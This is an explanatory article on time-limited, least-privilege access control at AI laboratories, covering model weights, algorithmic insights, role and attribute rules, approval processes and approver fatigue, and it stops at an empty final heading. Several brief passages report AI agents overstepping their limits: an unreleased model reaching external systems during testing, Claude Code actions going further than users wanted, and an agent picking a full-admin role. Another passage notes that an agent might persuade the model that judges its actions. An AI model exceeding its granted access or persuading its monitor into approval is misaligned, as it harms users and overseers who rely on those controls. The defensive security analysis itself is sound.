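# Time-limited, least-privilege access for researchers at AI laboratories

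## What researchers at an AI laboratory can reach, and who might misuse it

Time-limited, least-privilege access lets each person in an organisation reach only what their current task requires, and only for a set period. AI laboratories, the companies that train the most capable AI models, have reason to apply it to their own researchers, who work every day with files that outsiders would like to steal. OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) describes one such system, AccessManager, in which access to sensitive resources expires unless someone renews it.

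The most important of those files are the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A stolen copy is cheap to use, since RAND put the cost of running a model at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). A thief who runs the copy on private hardware also escapes the developer's restrictions and monitoring.

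### One researcher's day

A hypothetical researcher works at a laboratory organised roughly as OpenAI describes its own. She wants to know whether a new recipe for fine-tuning (further training a finished model on a smaller set of examples) makes the model better at mathematics.

A researcher begins by signing in with a password and a small hardware key. Both are credentials, which are used to prove an identity to a system. Tokens and digital certificates are also credentials. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial by Saltzer and Schroeder whose terms security engineers still use, defines authentication as verifying the identity of whoever makes a request. OpenAI uses Microsoft's identity service, Entra ID, to authenticate users and detect anomalous logins. A successful login shows that someone holds the researcher's credentials, but that person may not be the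 researcher.

She then opens the code repository and rewrites part of a training script. Authorisation, which means giving an identity access to particular information, determines what she may do there. A permission is one form of allowed access, and Saltzer and Schroeder give the example of permission to read as distinct from permission to write. The researcher might be able to read most of the repository but write only to her own branch.

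With the script ready, she starts a job on the compute cluster, the pool of AI chips that the laboratory's researchers share. OpenAI runs its cluster with Kubernetes, software that assigns jobs to machines, and uses roles to control what people and jobs may do there. A role is a named set of permissions that an administrator can grant together. Hers might let her start jobs, read their logs and stop the ones she started, but not change the network rules. Those rules help prevent theft by allowing jobs on OpenAI's research cluster to connect only to outside addresses on an approved list.

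The job needs training examples from the dataset store, which it opens with its own password. It fetches that password from the secrets store, a locked service that holds the credentials programs use, so that nobody has to paste them into code. Finally, the job needs the starting model's weights, which are kept in separate storage.

A laboratory can give a researcher standing access to model weights, which lasts until someone removes it, or just-in-time access, which opens when she needs it and closes automatically afterwards. With standing access, she could read the weights during her holiday or two years after moving to another team. If loading the weights takes three hours, standing access leaves them open to her account for the other 165 hours of the week without benefiting her. The Unix sudo command is a small version of just-in-time access, giving an ordinary account administrator rights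 to carry out a command. OpenAI sets an expiry date on access to its weight storage and requires more than one person to approve it.

In the afternoon the job finishes and the researcher runs the evaluation tools, which give the new model test questions and score its answers. These tools need to query the model, but they have no reason to copy the file that contains it. Under the principle of least privilege, every program and every user should work with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. Saltzer and Schroeder valued this principle chiefly because it limits the damage from an accident or error. *Security Design Principles* (2012) traces their list of principles back to Multics, an early multi-user computer system whose security Saltzer had described the year before they published the list.

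Least privilege limits what an identity can reach, and just-in-time access limits how long it can reach it. A laboratory can easily have one without the other. For example, it might give a researcher a very narrow permission that nobody ever removes, or an administrator role that lasts an hour but gives access to everything.

### Terabytes and a few lines of code

The weights are probably the easiest to restrict of the things the researcher accessed that day. They already ran to terabytes in 2024, according to RAND. A laboratory can keep them in a few guarded places, and most work with them does not require unrestricted access to the whole file.

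Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) lists caps on outbound bandwidth among the laboratory's defences, because they make large files slow to steal. For illustration, copying a two-terabyte file under a cap of 10 megabytes a second would take about 55 hours, which leaves time for an alarm to go off. At 1 megabyte a second it would take 23 days. Anthropic called its controls preliminary in May 2025 and expected to reach limits low enough to make undetected theft very difficult.

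The advantage of guarding a model's weights is lost if a second copy is kept somewhere less secure. In her talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025), co-lead of a task force on the most demanding level of laboratory security, mentioned that researchers sometimes still kept weights on their own laptops, though she expected laboratories to end the practice.

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) defines algorithmic insights as the novel techniques, methods and design know-how that materially improve AI systems. They include better ways to train a model, inexpensive methods for improving it after its main training, and techniques for running it faster or getting better answers from it. The researcher's fine-tuning recipe is one, if it works. It exists as a few changed lines in the repository, a paragraph in a planning document, a chart on her screen and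 something she knows. The same cap of 10 megabytes a second does little to protect it, because a two-kilobyte note describing it would take a fifth of a millisecond to send, and a colleague could remember it without copying anything.

The most valuable insights don't tend to be bulky either. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, who drew on a workshop with 20 experts, saw no strong correlation between an insight's strategic value and how easy it is to defend. Their example is the attention mechanism of the transformer, the design behind today's language models. An idea that compact could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party, while a training pipeline of tens of thousands of lines is harder to steal.

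A thief can use stolen weights immediately, but they are only one model, which becomes outdated. A stolen insight can improve every model the thief trains afterwards, if the thief has the chips, data and engineers to use it. A thief without these may be able to sell the insight to someone who has them. The gains can be large. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite research on language models from 2012 to 2023 in which better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given performance about every eight months, or nearly a threefold gain each year. Anyone who holds the weights can also work out some of the techniques that went into them.

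An access system can't remove what a researcher has already learned. If she reads a recipe on Thursday, she still knows it after the laboratory closes the document to her on Friday. Expiry dates should therefore help a good deal to protect weights, but do little to protect a short idea that someone has already understood. Protecting such an idea depends on who is allowed to read it in the first place.

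The remaining assets from her day vary in value. RAND points out that developers often scrape training data from public sources or buy it from commercial aggregators, so they have less exclusive control over it, although a new method of cleaning or selecting data counts as an insight. The contents of the secrets store have little value in themselves, but a stolen key gives access to another system. A thief could also use the evaluation tools to collect the model's answers and train an imitation on them. This is called distillation, and RAND includes it in its catalogue of 38 routes to stealing weights.

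### A stolen login, a disloyal employee and a slip

Suppose the weights or the recipe leak from the laboratory, and investigators trace the leak to the researcher's account. The logs record a valid login and an action that her permissions allowed. These entries may look much the same whether a stranger, the researcher or an accident caused the leak.

An outsider may use a researcher's credentials. RAND lists several ways to gain such access: tricking a person into giving it up, guessing or cracking a password, finding an exposed credential, and using limited illegitimate access to gain more. The outsider starts with whatever the researcher's account can do at that moment, which is the argument for making grants narrow and short. If the account has no current access to anything sensitive, the outsider must still request it and get past an approver, or find another way in.

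Access can also be misused by insiders, meaning employees, contractors or partners to whom the laboratory legitimately gave it. Some act out of grievance, and RAND also lists bribery, extortion and the planting of a job candidate. Expiring access helps less against insiders, because they can request it again with a plausible reason, and colleagues who trust them may well approve. The 32 experts RAND interviewed generally agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk. Anthropic had more than 100 security controls around its model weights by May 2025, but still named more sophisticated insiders as an area for further work. Thiergart would also count the AI models themselves as insiders.

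A researcher can also expose secrets without meaning any harm. She might copy the weights into a folder that half the company can read, or describe the training recipe to a friend at a conference. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues count inadvertent disclosure, in casual conversation or in a conference talk, among the major risks, and they doubt that technical controls alone can deal with it. Narrow permissions prevent some mistakes, but not those made in conversation. For example, a computing job that cannot write to the shared folder cannot put the weights there by accident.

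OpenAI claims that AccessManager reduces the risk of both unauthorised internal access and compromised employee accounts. The company gives no figures for either effect, and there is no reason to expect the two to be the same size.

RAND's five security levels classify defences by the attackers they should stop. Security Level 1 (SL1) should stop amateurs, including hackers who launch untargeted attacks. SL2 should stop most professionals who attack opportunistically and with moderate effort. SL3 is for organised cybercrime, industrial espionage and insiders. SL4 should withstand most standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies, the kind of operation that the top cyber powers can mount more than 100 times a year. SL5 is for the few operations to which the most capable states give top priority, and RAND considered it unachievable in 2024. The scale does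 not cover insiders until SL3, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks to a system at SL2. Measures against insiders also hinder outsiders who pose as employees. The levels are informed estimates, based on expert judgement and published cases rather than tests. Thiergart guessed in May 2025 that most leading laboratories were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, but stressed that this was her own estimate. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues have since created a parallel scale for insights. A laboratory might reasonably aim for a lower or higher level on that scale than it does for weights.

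### Research changes faster than permissions

By evening the researcher's results look odd. The model has improved at algebra but got worse at geometry, and she suspects the starting model is the cause. To check, she wants two earlier versions of the weights and another team's dataset. Her access request that morning covered neither, and she could not have known then that she would need them.

OpenAI says that its researchers run diverse, quickly changing experiments and need enough access to be productive, but that its research environment must also protect model weights and algorithmic secrets from theft. It adds that exceptions are sometimes vital, with other controls to compensate.

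The laboratory could give a researcher a broad role from the start, so that she never waits for access. Anyone who steals her login can then reach everything she might need that year, and if 300 researchers hold the same role, stealing any one of their logins gives a thief the same access. Or the laboratory could limit her to the access she requested that morning. If she needs other files later that day, she either loses the evening's work or asks a colleague to send them some other way, which creates an extra copy that nobody is guarding.

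Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect strong protection of insights to restrict daily work more widely than strong protection of weights would, because insights are spread across people, conversations and documents. Many people in a research team often need access to a technique for training a model before anyone can apply or improve it. Thiergart thinks that the extreme compartmentalisation of secret American government programmes, where people see only their own part of the work, would reduce productivity at AI laboratories by a prohibitive amount.

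The experts RAND consulted disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted that the weights cannot be secure unless a laboratory cuts the number aggressively, for instance to the low tens. Others thought such a cut unnecessary, unfeasible or unjustified. To ease the dispute, RAND suggests letting researchers run experiments on the weights through software that makes copying them difficult.

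## Deciding how narrow a grant should be

The researcher whose model got worse at geometry wants two checkpoints (copies of a model's weights saved during training) and another team's dataset. The access system has to turn this request into a grant, which gives one identity one permission on a stated resource for a stated period.

Cloud providers have policy languages for writing such permissions. *Permissions on the Loose* (Yeboah-Duako and Datta, 2026) breaks a rule in Amazon's language into four components: who it applies to, which resource it covers, which actions it concerns, and whether it allows or denies them. The researcher only needs to read two files. If her rule covers the whole bucket (a container for files in cloud storage), it gives her access to every other model in there, and if it also covers every action, she could delete them all. Broad rules are quicker to type. In Amazon's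 S3 storage service, one asterisk in place of an action's name grants all 106 actions, although most applications need only a few.

### From a checkpoint's name to a permission

A laboratory can only write a rule for a particular checkpoint if it knows that the checkpoint exists, who is responsible for it and how sensitive it is. A resource catalogue records this. The entry for an older checkpoint might list the team that trained it as the owner, its sensitivity label as "restricted", and the cluster that holds it. The system sends each access request to the owner, and the label determines how much scrutiny the request gets.

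The catalogue can also link each resource to the roles that grant access to it. A search for the checkpoint might then return three roles: one for reading this checkpoint, one for reading everything the team has trained, and one for administering the whole storage account. All three would solve the researcher's problem, but she should get the narrowest one.

Meta (2025) described a catalogue of this kind for its data warehouse. Tables sit at the bottom of a hierarchy, below the on-call engineers who manage them, then teams, then larger parts of the company. Meta modelled its roles partly on the same structure. Engineers used to find data by asking teammates or reading other people's code, which worked while most access stayed within closely related teams. AI work cuts across those teams, so Meta has added AI agents that help people find and request data.

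One agent looks for a less restricted table that would answer the employee's question, or rewrites the query to leave out restricted columns. Another opens a small part of a table for the employee to explore, within a daily budget based on how much data the employee typically reads. A third drafts the permission request and negotiates with an agent acting for the data's owner, although Meta still kept a human involved at that stage. A rule-based risk check backs up the agents' decisions on these previews in case an agent malfunctions or someone attacks it.

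An AI laboratory could use the same approach to avoid some grants. If someone has already tested the older checkpoints on geometry, the researcher may only need the scores. A daily data limit of a few gigabytes would also help protect weights, much as a bandwidth cap does, but it wouldn't protect a training recipe short enough to fit within the limit.

### The same rule written with roles and with attributes

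Suppose a laboratory keeps its mathematics models in a bucket called math-weights. It wants people on the mathematics project to read the checkpoints, but only from the laboratory's own computers and on the research network. With role-based access control, an administrator creates a role and puts people in it:

```
Role:      math-checkpoint-reader
Allows:    list and read files
Resource:  math-weights/checkpoints
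Members:   the 12 people on the mathematics project
```

With attribute-based access control, the system checks properties of the person, the file and the circumstances every time someone makes a request:

```
Allow listing and reading in math-weights/checkpoints if
  the person's project is the same as the file's project, and
  the person is on the list for the file's compartment, and
  the laboratory manages the device and it has current updates, and
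  the request comes from the research network
```

A compartment is a project or body of information open only to a named list of people. The role can't include the device and network conditions, so the laboratory would have to enforce them elsewhere. *Mining Least Privilege Attribute Based Access Control Policies* (Sanders and Yue, 2019) gives a similar example of a database backup that should run only at certain hours and from certain network addresses. Rules built only from users, operations and objects can't express those limits.

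If a researcher moves to the speech project, the attribute rule ends her access as soon as the staff directory lists her new project, while the role lets her keep it until the role expires or someone removes her. A laboratory with 20 projects, three sensitivity levels and separate permissions for reading and writing would also need 120 roles to cover every combination, but might need only a few attribute rules.

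Attribute rules depend on accurate labels, however. If someone files a checkpoint under the wrong project, the wrong team can open it without anyone approving a request. Attribute rules also make it harder to find out who can read a given file. An administrator can look up a role's members in a list, but has to check an attribute rule against every employee and device. Sanders and Yue call the flexibility of attribute rules both a strength and a hindrance, because administrators must decide which attributes matter and then check that the resulting policy is sound.

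### How AccessManager narrows a request

OpenAI's AccessManager, as the company described it in June 2024, grants access through roles. A researcher searches for the resource she wants, and an OpenAI model (GPT-4 in 2024) suggests roles that would give her access to it. OpenAI said it used a model because people otherwise fall back on broad, generic roles. The researcher checks the suggestion when making the request, and approvers check it again if the role's policy requires more than one approver.

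AccessManager sends each request to the approvers named in a policy, rather than having a central office decide them all. The policy can be strict or flexible depending on the resource. An ordinary log folder might need little scrutiny, while weight storage gets a strict policy, with several approvers and a grant that expires unless someone renews it.

OpenAI hasn't published how often the suggested role is the narrowest one that works. The human checks probably catch a role that's too narrow more easily than one that's too broad. A researcher notices missing access within a minute, because the file won't open, but she has no reason to complain about extra access when everything works. An approver who doesn't know the storage layout may not notice it either.

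A later job advertisement, OpenAI's *Engineering Manager, Identity & Access Platform*, describes plans for the new manager's team to replace broad standing privilege with access tiered by risk. Routine access would be automatic, sensitive access would depend on context and expire, and emergency access would be exceptional. The team would also build an "access graph" and a catalogue of resources that records their ownership, sensitivity, environment and usage. The advertisement doesn't define "access graph", but security engineers generally mean a map of which identities can reach which resources, and by what route. Such a map could show, for example, that a researcher without permission to read the weights can still start a job that reads them.

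OpenAI wants the same platform to cover AI agents, with time limits, permissions for specific actions, a record of who is responsible for each action, and no shared credentials. These are plans for a team to carry out, so they don't show how access at OpenAI works today. Later, in August 2026, OpenAI said it was tightening permissions across its research systems after an unreleased model reached external systems during internal cyber testing, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*.

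### Over-privilege and under-privilege

A grant can include permissions that someone doesn't use (over-privilege) or leave out permissions that they need (under-privilege). Sanders and Yue treat an access policy as a prediction of what people will need, so anyone can later score it against what those people did.

For illustration, suppose there are 20 permissions the mathematics researcher could conceivably have had this week. They fall into four groups:

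| | She needed it | She did not need it |
|---|---|---|
| Granted | 4: list the bucket's contents, read the starting checkpoint, read the mathematics dataset, write to her results folder | 2: overwrite the starting checkpoint, delete it |
| Refused | 3: read two earlier checkpoints, read another team's dataset | 11: for example, change the network rules or read the speech team's weights |

She needed seven permissions and got four of them, so the true positive rate is 4/7, or 57%, and the remaining 43% is under-privilege. She also got two of the 13 permissions she didn't need, so the false positive rate, which measures over-privilege, is 2/13, or 15%. Neither rate means much without the other, because a laboratory could eliminate over-privilege by refusing every permission, or under-privilege by granting them all.

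The rates also leave out how much each mistake matters. Permission to delete a checkpoint is more dangerous than permission to list file names, yet each counts once. The risk from an unneeded permission also grows the longer it stays in force, as Sanders and Yue point out.

### Trimming permissions from usage logs

Users report having too few permissions because it stops their work, but administrators usually have to check the logs to find accounts with too many. If an account has had permission to delete checkpoints for 90 days and has never used it, an administrator can probably remove that permission.

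*Automatically Reducing Privilege for Access Control Policies* (D'Antoni, Ding and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool that does this for Amazon's cloud. In its example, an instructor sets up a storage bucket for teaching assistants before she knows how the folders will be organised. She lets them perform any action whose name begins with "Get" or "Put" anywhere in the bucket, and use every function of the encryption service from any internet address. Then she holds a practice session and collects the logs.

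The tool compares her policy with the requests in the logs and tightens each line. The assistants can now download files only from the autumn term's folder and upload only to the folder for graded work. They can encrypt and decrypt with only one key, from one range of addresses. The new policy must still allow everything in the logs and never allow anything the old policy refused. It also keeps the old policy's structure so the instructor can see what changed.

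If D'Antoni and colleagues had allowed only the exact requests in the logs, the policy would have failed as soon as a student submitted a file with a new name. *Mining Attribute-Based Access Control Policies from Logs* (2014) likewise allows the policies it generates to include permissions that the logs don't show. Someone still has to decide how far to go beyond the logs. *Auditing the Hand-Written Inputs of Learned Access Control* (2026) cites earlier work which found that no method of this kind produces a completely accurate policy, so people have to revise the results.

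In tests on real Amazon accounts, the tool took less than five seconds per policy and removed up to 99% of the allowed actions. The trimmed policies still allowed every request in a set that D'Antoni and colleagues had held back for testing. This is encouraging for applications that do much the same thing every day. But the method assumes that the logs contain no malicious requests. If a thief was already reading weights with a stolen login during those 90 days, the tool would count those reads as normal use and keep the permission.

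### Programs are easier to predict than researchers

The published measurements of excess permissions come from ordinary cloud computing, not from AI laboratories. Yeboah-Duako and Datta examined 789 open-source applications built on AWS Lambda, an Amazon service that runs small pieces of code on demand. They used the source code to work out which permissions each application needed, then compared these with the permissions its developers had granted. On average, an application needed 1.55 permissions, but its developers had granted it 418.75.

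Despite those averages, fewer than half of the applications (47.7%) had any excess. Much of the excess came from wildcards such as the asterisk. Applications that used them had an average over-privilege ratio 274 times higher than those that didn't. Sharing one policy among all of an application's functions also increased the excess. Shared policies had a ratio of about 96, compared with 3.6 for policies written for a single function. A laboratory that gives every researcher the same role is making a similar choice, although nobody has measured whether the excess would be as large. The study didn't measure under-privilege, because Yeboah-Duako and Datta assumed that every policy already allowed what its application needed.

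Developers write overly broad rules partly out of carelessness, but also because a narrow rule requires knowing which permissions each operation needs. *Least Privilege Calls to Amazon Web Services* found Amazon's documentation of these permissions inadequate, so the researchers had to work them out themselves for 707 operations in five services.

Sanders and Yue measured both errors for human users. They obtained 4.7 million log entries covering 38 users at a software company over 16 months. The company had an "allow all" policy, so the logs show what people did when almost nothing restricted them. Sanders and Yue generated rules from one period of the logs and tested them on the next period.

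Attribute rules did much better than role rules. With 30 days of logs, they granted more of the permissions people went on to need than role rules did with 120 days. They also withheld more of the unneeded ones than role rules did with three days. On a combined score where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance, attribute rules reached 0.9973 and role rules 0.9269. However, the role method was a simple one that granted whatever people had used during the observation period.

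A policy that scores 0.9973 is also less safe than the score suggests. That comparison involved at least 1.5 billion possible combinations of user, action, resource and circumstances, so a policy that wrongly allowed just 1% of them would allow about 15 million combinations it should deny. Most would be harmless, but a single harmful one could be enough for a thief.

Sanders and Yue left out program-generated log entries because programs behave so consistently that good rules for them are easy to derive. People varied far more. The average active user performed about 66 different kinds of action in the first month, with a standard deviation of 76, and the average over the full 16 months was 168. The two averages don't cover exactly the same users, but the gap suggests that one month of logs misses much of what a person will eventually do.

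Exploratory research is probably even harder to predict. No one could have predicted from last month's logs that the mathematics researcher would want the older checkpoints today, and the checkpoint she needs next week may not exist yet. An attribute rule can cover that future checkpoint in advance if it belongs to her project, but it can't do the same for another team's dataset. Logs are also out of date when someone changes projects, because they record what she used in her old job and she now needs permissions for the new one.

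A laboratory could reasonably keep grants very narrow for repetitive work, such as nightly training jobs, and where mistakes could do serious damage, such as the right to delete or overwrite weights. For reading new material, how narrow a grant should be depends largely on how quickly the laboratory can correct a wrong refusal. *Minimizing Privilege Assignment Errors in Cloud Services* (Sanders and Yue, 2018) describes access policies as always imperfect, with a trade-off between the risk of over-privilege and the effort of correcting under-privilege. If 300 researchers are each wrongly refused once a week, the laboratory loses ten hours of work a week when each refusal takes two minutes to get past, and 2,400 hours when each takes an eight-hour day.

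### Information tenting

Narrow file permissions don't stop a colleague from explaining what the files contain. The Financial Times reported in July 2025, citing unnamed people close to OpenAI, that the company addressed this with "information tenting". Only people admitted to a project could see its code and data or discuss it. For example, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security*, staff working on the o1 model, codenamed Strawberry, could discuss it only with colleagues who also had access.

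SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025), citing the same report, states that the tents made it harder for teams to work together and slowed development. "It got very tight – you either had everything or nothing," one person told the newspaper. The same person added that OpenAI later became more selective, giving more people access to the things they needed but not to other things. This is one anonymous account, so it doesn't show how common the problem was.

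The complaint does describe a weakness of any compartment with a single boundary. Suppose someone outside the tent needs one chart from the project. If the laboratory refuses, the result is under-privilege. If it admits her, she also gets the code, the plans and the training recipe, which is over-privilege. Dividing the project into smaller tents reduces the excess but leaves more people without access to something they need.

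Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe a solution that changes the information instead of moving the access boundary. In their hypothetical example, one team has developed a training recipe that saves a lot of computing power. Dr. Chen, who works on another team, is deciding which data to collect next. She needs to know how the recipe's efficiency depends on the mix of training data, but she doesn't need the recipe itself.

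With no compartments, a colleague pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of employees can read, and Dr. Chen downloads it to her laptop. At the second of the report's five security levels for insights, her manager asks the other team's lead, who sends a summary of how efficiency varies with the data. This arrangement relies on good judgement and custom. At the third level, each compartment has a codeword and a list of authorised people, which the access system enforces. The compartment's owner must authorise the summary, and the monitoring system raises an alert because nothing has passed between these two compartments before. An intruder who broke into Dr. Chen's systems would find the summary but not the recipe.

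At the fourth level, each compartment has its own encryption keys, and two people must approve the transfer. At the fifth level, Dr. Chen doesn't know who works on the recipe, and two people hand her the summary on a storage device under supervision.

Only people who already know the recipe can write that summary, so each request takes time from the researchers whose work the laboratory most wants to protect. Dr. Chen can't check what they left out. For example, if the recipe behaves oddly with computer code in the training data and the writer didn't think this was worth mentioning, she may spend months collecting the wrong data without knowing what she should have asked.

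## Approving a request, including in an emergency

Suppose the mathematics researcher requests three things this evening: the logs from a colleague's training job, a dataset belonging to another team, and the two older checkpoints. The laboratory could approve the logs automatically, ask the owner about the dataset, and require a second person to authorise access to the checkpoints. It also needs a way to grant access in an emergency, when waiting for approval could do more damage than letting someone in without it.

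### Automatic approval by rule

A program checks the request for access to the logs against conditions that an administrator wrote beforehand, and no person reviews it. The conditions might be, for example, that the researcher belongs to the mathematics project and is using one of the laboratory's own laptops. The program should record the request and the rule that allowed it, so that an investigator can later find everyone else who gained access under the same rule.

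A rule that is too broad will also approve an attacker's requests. Someone who has taken over the researcher's laptop, for example, meets both of the conditions above. Automatic approval therefore suits resources that an attacker could do little harm with, and actions that a colleague can easily undo.

People who tire of approving requests one at a time tend to write broad rules. Claude Code, Anthropic's AI agent for programming, has usually asked users for permission before running a command, unless they had written a rule allowing it. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written such a rule for shell commands by June 2026. Five percent allowed any shell command, and another 43% allowed any script in Python or a similar language, which is nearly as permissive.

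Anthropic's replacement for these prompts is an automatic approver called auto mode. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes three tiers. The first allows a fixed list of harmless actions, such as reading and searching files, plus anything covered by the user's own narrow rules. The second allows edits inside the project's folder, because people can review them later through version control. The third sends everything else to a language model, which judges whether the user authorised the action. The model first makes a quick decision, leaning towards blocking, then takes longer to review whatever it flagged.

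In a test on 10,000 real actions from Anthropic's own staff, auto mode blocked only 0.4% of the harmless ones. But it let through 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone further than the user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user said earlier as consent. Anthropic doesn't offer auto mode as a substitute for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure.

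A laboratory could sort access requests in much the same way, using fixed rules for harmless requests, a model for less obvious ones and a person for anything serious. The model could also check whether a role matches its stated purpose. In one case at Anthropic, someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing, and Claude chose a role with full administrative control of the account. Anthropic says auto mode caught the mismatch.

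Anthropic hides an AI agent's explanations from the model that judges its actions, because the agent might otherwise persuade that model to grant approval. A human approver often has little information besides the requester's explanation.

### Approval by the resource's owner

The request for the dataset goes to the team that owns it. The owner in this invented case might see something like this:

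```
Requester:  a researcher on the mathematics project
Role:       geometry-data-reader
Allows:     list and read files
Period:     3 days
Reason:     "Find out whether the geometry examples explain the drop in scores"
```

The owner knows the data, so they can judge whether it would answer the researcher's question and perhaps suggest a better dataset. They might also ask why the researcher wants three days for a check that should take an afternoon. The log should record the request exactly as the owner saw it, with the owner's name, the decision and the time. It should include refusals, because otherwise a researcher turned down by one owner could ask another who doesn't know about the refusal.

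Owners know little about who is submitting a request. A thief with a researcher's login can copy the wording of her earlier requests, so the new one will look normal. If the stated reason is just "debugging", the owner has almost nothing to judge the request by. Refusing a colleague is also more awkward than approving the request.

Sometimes the owner of a resource isn't there to approve a request. *The Australian PCEHR system* (2017) proposes Log-in-Pair for Australia's electronic health records, in which staff could open sensitive records only after a "super-user" had authorised them. If all the super-users are away, routine work stops. A laboratory can avoid this by naming more approvers for each resource, but then a requester with a weak reason can look for the most lenient approver.

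### Anthropic's two-party control

The checkpoints are the most sensitive of the three things the researcher requested. In its May 2025 report on its ASL-3 protections (a set of safeguards for more capable models), Anthropic describes a two-party control for any employee who needs access to model weights. The employee must authenticate with a physical security key and provide a justification. A second party must then authorise the access at the time of the request. Permission expires automatically after a limited period.

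The physical key stops a thief who has only the researcher's password. The second person can check the justification, and investigators can later compare it with what the researcher did. Because authorisation happens at the time of the request, the second person can judge her current reason for access, which a manager who put her on a list last year couldn't have done. The time-out ends her access if she forgets to end it herself. Anthropic adds that the control helps its security team detect attacks because the team has less to monitor.

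Anthropic's report doesn't give the length of the period, the rules on who may act as the second party, or the number of requests the company refuses. It lists "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses" to the company's controls among the work still to do. Anyone who bypassed the two-party control could reach the weights alone.

When Anthropic announced the new protections, it presented two-party authorisation as an established practice at other security-conscious organisations. OpenAI had described its own version a year earlier.

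Someone who can change the access system's code could remove the requirement for a second person's approval, so changes to that code need a second person's approval too. OpenAI requires multi-party approval to merge code into the branch from which it deploys its research infrastructure. Anthropic requires extra reviews for some changes to the repositories that hold model weights and security infrastructure.

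### One stolen account, or two people working together

Anthropic claims that its control makes a single compromised account less likely to expose the weights. This is plausible, since a thief with the researcher's login would still need an approver to grant access.

Requiring a colleague's approval gives less protection when more colleagues can approve a request. Suppose, for illustration, that attackers have a 2% chance of taking over any given account in a year, and that takeovers are independent. If only one named colleague can approve the researcher's requests, the chance that attackers get both accounts is 2% of 2%, or 1 in 2,500. If any of 50 colleagues can approve them, attackers have a 64% chance of getting at least one approver's account, and about a 1 in 80 chance of getting the researcher's account as well. Real takeovers aren't independent, because one convincing fake login page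 can fool several people in the same week.

A thief may not need to make a request. If malicious software is already running on the researcher's laptop when she gets a legitimate approval, it can read the checkpoints through her open grant. The approver did nothing wrong and couldn't have noticed. Only the grant's narrow scope, its time-out and whatever the monitoring system picks up can limit the damage.

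Two employees who agree to steal the weights can satisfy every step of the approval process. Both have keys, so one can write a sensible justification and the other can authorise it. Anthropic's ASL-3 standard doesn't aim to stop sophisticated insiders, a group that includes anyone who can request access to systems that process weights. Requiring a second person's approval still makes theft harder for an employee acting alone, who must deceive a colleague or try to recruit one, and the colleague might report the attempt.

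An approver who authorises every request without reading it is more useful to a thief than an accomplice would be, because the thief doesn't have to trust the approver with the plan.

### How closely people look

Some of the best recent evidence on careless approval comes from users of Claude Code, who decide whether an AI agent may run a command. Anthropic reports that they approve 97% of its permission prompts, and an earlier figure from the company was 93%. These rates alone don't prove much, because most commands are harmless and a careful person would approve nearly all of them too.

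Anthropic therefore ran an experiment in which it knew the right answer. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were taking part in an evaluation, but not which behaviour it measured. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

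Anthropic published these results to support making auto mode the default in its own product, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers also weren't protecting their own code. Someone who approves access to model weights at a laboratory might see only a few requests a week, mostly from people they know, and their name goes on the record next to each decision. They would probably do better than 13.6%, although we can't tell from the experiment how much better.

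The decline over a session is probably more relevant to laboratories than the average, because it suggests that each additional routine request makes an approver less likely to notice a dangerous one. If so, having the people who guard the weights also approve every request for a log folder would make the weights less safe.

Claude Code's users also examine some decisions more closely than others. They reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval. Many who do presumably just want a different approach, so the figure doesn't measure how well they spot danger, but they clearly read the plans. An access request that explains what the researcher will do with the checkpoints might get more attention than one that lists a role and a file path.

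A laboratory could run the same kind of experiment on its own approvers. The security team would occasionally send a fake request that nobody should authorise and count how many approvers refused it.

### One malicious request in 10,000

Even an attentive approver has a hard job if malicious requests are very rare. In an invented example, a laboratory receives 10,000 requests for access to weights, and one is malicious. Its approvers refuse 1% of honest requests, because the reason is unclear or the role looks too broad, and they have a 50% chance of refusing the malicious one.

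| | Honest requests | Malicious requests |
|---|---|---|
| Received | 9,999 | 1 |
| Refused | about 100 | 0.5 on average |
| Approved | about 9,899 | 0.5 on average |

About one refusal in 200 stops a malicious request, and the other 199 obstruct colleagues doing their jobs. If approvers were only as observant as Anthropic's testers, with a 13.6% chance of catching a malicious request, the figure would fall to about one in 740. An approver who handles 200 requests a year would see a malicious one about once every 50 years, so they will mostly learn from experience that requests are fine.

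Review could still be worthwhile, depending on what it protects. Suppose each wrong refusal costs the laboratory $1,000 in lost research time and each review costs $10 of an approver's time. Reviewing the 10,000 requests then costs about $200,000, including the wrong refusals, and has an even chance of stopping one theft. That is worthwhile if the theft would do more than $400,000 of damage. Copying the weights of a model that cost $78 million to train could easily do that much damage, but reading an ordinary log folder almost certainly wouldn't.

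The example somewhat overstates how well review works, because it gives the thief only one attempt. If the thief then asks a second approver, who doesn't know about the first refusal and judges independently, the thief's chance of success rises from 50% to 75%.

It also leaves out the main argument for review, which is that people behave differently when they expect a colleague to read their request. An employee who is tempted to copy the weights may decide not to ask, and the deterred theft never appears among the 10,000 requests. Deterrence can work even if the approver is careless, as long as the employee doesn't know that. It should work less well on an outsider with a stolen login, who has no job to lose and may be in another country.

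Review also records the researcher's stated reason and who approved the request. If she wrote that she wanted to compare geometry scores and then copied both checkpoints to an unfamiliar server, an investigator can see the contradiction at once, even though the approver may have had no reason to refuse. The record helps to identify the culprit and might prevent a second theft, but it can't undo the first.

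### Emergency access

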